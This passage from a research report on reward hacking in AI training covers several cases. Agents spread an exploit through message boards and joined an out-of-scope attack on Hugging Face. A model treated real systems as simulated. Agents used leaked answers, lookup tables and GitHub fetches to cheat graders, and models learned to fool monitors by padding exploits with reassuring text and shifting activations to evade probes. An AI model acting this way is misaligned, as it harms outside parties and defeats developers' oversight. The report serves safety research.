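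The OpenAI incident came close to this. Wijk and colleagues report that after one agent posted a way into Hugging Face and another reproduced it, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined the attack within a day, although they realised it was out of scope. Most of them would probably never have found the exploit alone, and it spread without any training step in between.

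The agents also did things together that they probably could not have done alone. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but gave the others useful information. A count of rewards per episode would not predict this, because the agent that took the risk gave up its own chance of a reward. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behavior, but the investigation did not cover that training. The spread needed no change in the parameters, though the agents' willingness to join may have come from earlier training.

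Messages can also outlast the run that produced them. In AISI's tests, one agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these notes. Restoring an earlier copy of the model would not have prevented this, because the restored copy could have read the same notes.

Deleting the messages and closing the channel, however, stops this kind of spread at once, whereas Beigi and colleagues' model kept its knowledge of the exploits long after sound training had made them rare. The attack on Hugging Face had slowed by the morning of 12 July, when many runs had ended, including those of all the agents the investigators identified as its main coordinators. It also produced little that helped the agents fool the scorer. But OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. If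 reading the boards helped an agent earn reward, training would have reinforced the habit of looking for them.

### Spread through memory

A single agent that remembers earlier tasks can also carry an exploit from one task to the next. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built text games in which the model can also browse a mock file system. They planted exploits there, such as a hidden file containing the answer. A program records a hack whenever the model opens the file, so nobody has to judge whether the model cheated.

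In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, with a full memory of earlier games. Roth and colleagues ran three models 20 times each, and two others did not hack in this set-up. The three often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first opened the file, and then they almost always opened it in later games. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive".

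The recurrence is clear, but it has several possible explanations. If half the runs had used a model that cheats in 90% of games and the other half a model that never cheats, the overall rate would be 45%, yet the rate after a first hack would be about 90% even if the first hack had no effect. The model also learns where the file is, which makes the next hack easier without making the model more willing to cheat. Wiping the model's memory after the first hack would help separate these explanations. Roth and colleagues also concede that a model may open a file out of curiosity, and the game's instructions did not forbid it.

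For a developer, the practical result is much the same. An agent with a lasting memory has to find an exploit only once, so its hack rate on the first task is a poor guide to its rate on the tenth. Even without this effect, longer series of games have higher hack rates, because Roth and colleagues count a series as hacked if the model hacks in any of its games. A steady 10% chance per game would give a hack rate of 65% over ten games.

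They also found that harder puzzles led to more hacking in most models and games, and that forbidding hacking reduced it but did not end it. This fits the incidents, in which several of the agents faced exercises they could not solve as intended.

A model's own recent actions can have a similar effect within a single run. Anthropic replayed points at which Mythos 5 was about to do harm, and added a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time when it had taken one more turn since the reminder, and 40% of the time after three turns. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it analysed in depth.

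### Whether faulty training environments contributed

In August, Anthropic suggested that its incidents were at least partly related to its failure to remove every faulty environment from training, though it did not think cheating was the only cause. Its evidence was the experiment with 80 such environments.

Its later assessment reports that, in the simplified Hugging Face simulation, a model trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. This supports the idea that heavy training on exploits can lead a model to attack outsiders. It is weaker evidence about what caused the real incidents, because Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 were among the eight production models.

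The assessment found no definitive root cause. Anthropic looked most closely at what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, the copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1% of them that way.

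Mild forms of this habit fell from 3.4% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 2.0% late. If training had rewarded the habit, it should have become more common, as reward exploits do. The decline is therefore evidence against direct reinforcement, although Anthropic is unsure how closely the mild forms relate to the severe one.

Anthropic did find a more specific precedent in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes (one in 4,000), where the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of tasks that involve operating a computer through its graphical interface, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that it was in a simulation during training. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure,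 because so much of their training takes place in one. If so, environments without loopholes could teach the same assumption, and fixing every loophole would not remove it.

A lack of sound training environments may also have contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the other version, which its employees found more usable, and now considers it a mistake to have left those environments out. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a copy of the model saved partway through, using a wider range of such environments. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. An AI grader assigned these scores based on simulated scenarios. METR's independent investigation,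 commissioned by Anthropic, may lead to a different account of the causes.

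## Which loopholes to fix first

A developer may know of more loopholes than it can repair before a training run starts. On the dilution view, it should first repair those it expects to produce the most rewarded exploits, while on the security view it should not start until it has closed them all. Three hypothetical loopholes in the earlier run of 1,000,000 episodes, spread evenly over 1,000 environments, show the difference.

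| Loophole | Environments | Hack rate at the start | Rewarded exploits at that rate | Most the exploit could earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the program that runs all the tests | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Answer file left in one workspace | 1 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One sandbox with an open internet connection | 1 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 1,000 |

Ranked by the number of exploits at the starting rate, the shared bug and the answer file tie, and the open connection comes last. The tie is misleading because the answer file already produces all the exploits it can, while the shared bug could produce a thousand times as many if the exploit spreads. There is about a 10% chance that a model uses the open connection to attack somebody else's computer, and later training can't undo that. A developer who ranks by frequency should therefore also look at the last column and deal with irreversible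 harms separately. The security rule is right for the open connection, but it doesn't help a developer choose between the other two when time is short.

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic sorted its environments by possible damage. It paused the higher-risk ones for several weeks and added a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape the sandbox. Most training has resumed, but some high-risk environments will stay paused until a person has reviewed them.

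### Closing every hole before training

Anthropic came closest to the security standard in April 2026, when it froze all changes to its production environments for a month and rebuilt its review process. Rewards and environments must now meet an agreed specification. The environments it flagged, over 10% of the mix, could return only after their owners fixed them and they passed a new certification.

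The overhaul also addressed accidental training on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic had found in some runs. Counting reward exploits would not have revealed this problem. Anthropic tries to avoid such training because it can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations and changed the system to make a repeat less likely.

Even this review missed some flawed environments, and others stayed in training because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. If dilution protects the model, reviewers can leave a doubtful flag on a single task for later, but if a single loophole can act like a breach, they should keep the environment out of training until someone has shown it to be sound. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, which moves it towards the stricter rule. It does not report how many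 correct flags its reviewers dismissed.

Other developers use AI agents to look for loopholes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a project in which one agent attacks a task, another repairs it and a third tries to solve it. The project found that 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks, about 16%, were hackable. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi ran several rounds of such attacks on its environments and still audited episodes throughout training, because an improving model may discover shortcuts the attackers missed. If so, a developer can't meet the security standard through inspection before training alone, however thorough it is.

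### What the Avalon-M1 audits found

For the *Avalon-M1* team, the real test of its environments came during training. It audited the episodes every one to three days, with 10,000 to 100,000 of them in each round, across 147 environments. Each round used four kinds of check:

- conditions that should hold everywhere, such as a single final result per episode;
- the share of episodes lost to crashes;
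- suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files or fetching code from hosting sites;
- scores, including clusters of episodes with exactly the same score and the three best episodes in each environment, whose submitted work the team rebuilt to see what it did.

The team confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

This method suits the frequency view. A round covers roughly 70 to 700 episodes per environment on average, and even if none of 700 episodes contains an exploit, the hack rate could still be up to about 0.4%. But looking at the best scores draws attention to the exploits that training is about to reinforce most strongly, even if they are rare.

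The 305 fixes included the following kinds of loophole. The categories overlap, so one collection of environments can appear in several rows.

| Fault | Typical form | Collections repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked reference answers | Answers or names of hidden tests in feedback or error messages | 60 |
| Constant answers | Always answering "fail" earns much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A program the agents should write from scratch calls an existing tool | 15 |
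| Solutions within reach | The fix sits in the code's history or on a public website | 14 |
| Badly designed rewards | Reward grows with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| Lookup tables | The program stores outputs for the public test inputs | 2 |

The team also repaired faults that were not loopholes, such as broken tasks and wrong grades in 34 collections. These faults matter because training pushes the model away from honest work that wrongly gets a zero.

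One of the exploits that earned the most reward was a lookup table, a type that would come last in a ranking by number of environments. Agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. One agent ran the official compiler over the public test programs and stored the results. The environment renamed variables and changed the spacing in the test programs to prevent this, but the agent's lookup ignored those changes. Its table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. Stronger alterations made the table miss 98.6% of the time. The team thinks the only complete fix is to generate new programs for each test.

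Closing one route often moved the cheating to another. After the team removed the code history from one collection of bug-fixing tasks, the model fetched the code or its fix from GitHub instead in 24 of 66 audited episodes. Those episodes earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest, and accounted for about 87% of the total. The team drew the rule "Close the property, not the symptom" from such cases. Following it, the team stopped trusting anything inside the sandbox, kept reference answers outside it, and controlled network access host by host. This approach lowers an exploit's reach as well as its hack rate, because one change removes many routes at once.

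The team's tests with trivial strategies support the security view more directly. An empty submission, a constant answer or a program that always fails should score about zero, and a developer can check this without waiting for a model to find the trick. But hardening can also cause problems, and in 23 collections the team had to repair checks that blocked honest work or graders that hid results.

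### How much hardening achieves

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured the effect of hardening on 13 finished models from four companies. The models worked on multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data or searching logs, in an environment that followed common practice and left grading scripts and related data within their reach. They used an exploit in 6.5% of cases. Thaman then applied four hardening measures, separately and together.

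| Measure | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Fewer files within reach | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with strict format checks | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The models' success rate hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. If the four measures had worked independently, we would expect about 1.3% with all of them in place. The actual result was better, which fits the Avalon-M1 team's experience. A model blocked from one route may take another, so a single measure can look weaker than it is.

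The hardened environments can still be exploited, so they fail if a single exploit counts as a breach. Hardening does make exploits much less frequent, but that was measured on finished models, and training could amplify the exploits that remain. In the two-behaviour model from the section on rare exploits, an exploit that starts at 0.8% instead of 6.5% takes about three times as long to reach onset when training divides rewards by their standard deviation, and about seven times as long when it does not. Hardening would then leave more time to find the remaining loopholes.

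Thaman also made the tasks harder to do honestly without changing the available exploits, and all 13 models cheated more. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard tasks cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases on the harder ones, though these increases are too small to be conclusive on their own. A hack rate measured on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to a run with hard ones. Thaman expects hardening against exploits to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler ones.

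### Penalising exploits or discarding them

A developer can also leave a loophole open and intervene in training. The *MiMo-V2.6* team sets the reward of a confirmed exploit to zero before computing the group's advantages. The *IQuest-Q1* (2026) developers exclude such episodes from training. These choices resemble the penalty and the screening that *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compared.

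Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which a submission could replace the function that ran the tests. Before this training, the model did this, or tried to, in 0.09% of cases. After 200 updates without any countermeasure, it cheated 79% of the time. The researchers then added monitors of varying accuracy and trained three times with each combination of monitor and countermeasure, either a penalty or screening. With a perfect monitor, the final hack rate was about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Across all the monitors, with equal numbers of runs for each countermeasure, the final hack rate exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Honest performance was about 2.3 percentage points lower with the penalty than with screening at the same monitor accuracy, because some honest work was also penalized.

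Screening removes the exploits that the monitor catches, but those it misses still earn full reward, so cheating earns more on average than honest work that sometimes fails. A penalty counts the caught exploits too, which can bring the average reward for cheating below that of honest work.

Whether it does depends on the numbers. In this experiment, a correct program or an undetected exploit earned 3.5, and a wrong program in the right format earned 0.5. The penalty was 3. If the monitor catches 90% of exploits, cheating earns on average

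0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This scores higher than honest failure, and in one run the exploit became dominant. A penalty of 4 would lower the average to −0.1, but it would also punish wrongly flagged honest work more severely.

In a later paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) estimate that honest attempts earn about 1.25 on average when 35% of them succeed and the monitor wrongly flags 10%. By the same arithmetic, honest attempts with a success rate of h earn 0.2 + 3h, so cheating earns more on average only if h is below 20%. The untrained model solved about 20% of the training problems, which may be why the same monitor prevented cheating in some runs and failed in another. This threshold works like the one for dilution, with the monitor in place of sound environments. It also explains why Wong and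 colleagues found less cheating when they included easier problems.

The later study repeated each experiment ten times and got less encouraging results with realistic monitors. These included a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a language model acting as judge. In most runs, the model learned to cheat despite the penalty. When the judge was the monitor, the model surrounded its exploits with reassuring text. The share of exploits with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share with labeled, printed test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better at only 70% or 90% accuracy, because random errors leave no blind spot for the model to learn.

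The earlier study found a probe highly effective, with no cheating left after three penalty runs. That probe was trained on examples of cheating on the same kind of problem, unlike the standard probe in the later study. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on exploits from three earlier runs, it prevented cheating in repeats of those runs. It also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, but in those runs the model's internal activity shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score. Developers should therefore judge a monitor by how well it keeps working during training, which accuracy measured beforehand does little to predict.

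Penalties and screening can lower the hack rate, but the exploit still works everywhere it did before. They also come too late when an exploit does its harm on first use. Crude countermeasures can even speed up cheating, as Prime Intellect's ban on the letter "v" did.

### Confining what the model learns

The GRAFT method still rewards the exploit but controls where the model stores what it learns. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, add two small sets of neurons to the model's layers. An ordinary episode trains both sets. When a monitor flags an episode as an exploit, the update changes only the second set, which the developer deletes after training. The researchers also train the first set alone on a task without a loophole, so that the model stays usable after the deletion.

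They tested GRAFT with an 8-billion-parameter model on the number puzzles from *Countdown-Code*. The monitor could detect only one kind of exploit, rewriting the test to accept anything. With a penalty, the model stopped using this exploit and learned to remove the rule that each number may appear only once, which it did in about 26% of attempts. The monitor would have reported a hack rate of zero. With GRAFT, the model rewrote tests in up to 38% of episodes during training, but after the deletion it cheated in 1.6% of cases, down from 4.7% at the start. A penalty makes the undetected exploit the best one available, whereas under GRAFT the detected exploit still earns reward, so the model gains little by looking for another.

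Ward and colleagues also tested whether cheating spread to two sets of ordinary programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode. In the table, the totals for no countermeasure, the penalty and the sound task alone are sums of exploit types that the study lists separately.

| Model | Hack rate on HumanEval | Hack rate on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the puzzles | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| No countermeasure | 29% | 63% |
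| Penalty | 7% | 39% |
| GRAFT before the deletion | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| GRAFT after the deletion | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Sound task alone | 0.7% | 9% |

Of the measures tested so far, this one has the best evidence of limiting spread. But training on the sound task alone, which consisted of LeetCode problems, kept hack rates equally low and gave better honest results on both sets. The test problems also came in a format very similar to that of the puzzles. In four of five versions with less similar formats, cheating hardly spread even before the deletion, and deleting the neurons lowered honest performance by 3 to 7 points.

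When only half of the puzzles were hackable, the simpler method of inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT, and all the methods reached about the same honest performance. Dilution predicts roughly this result, although the prompts told the model which puzzles were sound. With GRAFT, if the model stops producing honest solutions, training has none to reinforce. Useful skills may also end up in the neurons that the developer deletes. The reinforcement learning experiments used single-step tasks and simple rule-based monitors with known blind spots.

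The two views differ most on GRAFT, which is not designed to reduce exploits while they are happening. People can accept a 38% hack rate during training if they are worried about the released model and the tendency disappears before release, but not if they are worried about what happens in the episodes. GRAFT suits a sealed programming sandbox but would be a bad choice for an environment with a route to the outside world.

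### What a tolerable hack rate would be measured against

None of these works gives a hack rate that a developer could accept, and they measure success differently. *Steering RL Training* compares each model with one trained on the same problems without the loophole, and counts a countermeasure as successful if the model cheats no more and solves no fewer problems than that comparison model. This is the most useful standard, but a developer can train a comparison model only if it knows about the loophole. Wong and colleagues' later paper mainly counts how many runs end up with more exploits than correct answers, so a run with 30% exploits and 35% correct answers would pass. Ward and colleagues compare the final rate with the rate before training.

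In the *MiMo-V2.6* run, confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of episodes throughout, but that is weak evidence of safety without an estimate of how many exploits the audit missed. If the audit caught 90% of them, a confirmed rate of 2% would imply that another 0.22% of episodes earned reward by cheating, or about 2,200 in a run of a million. That is more than Lyu and colleagues' exploits needed to take hold, so it could be far too many if they all used the same trick, or harmless if they were unrelated mistakes like those in Zhang's leaky tests.

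To tolerate contained exploits, a developer would therefore need to measure at least how many exploits earn reward undetected, how many environments the same trick works in, and how much more the model cheats on unfamiliar tasks than a comparison model with sound training. If the developer can't repair everything, Deng and colleagues' simulator could help rank tasks by how likely a known exploit is to spread from them.

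For irreversible harm, the acceptable risk would have to be set for the whole training run. To keep the chance of a single intrusion below 1% over a million episodes with access to the outside world, the chance per episode must be below one in 100 million. To confirm a rate that low, a developer would need to observe about 300 million episodes without an intrusion. Checking that the sandbox has no connection to the outside world is much easier.
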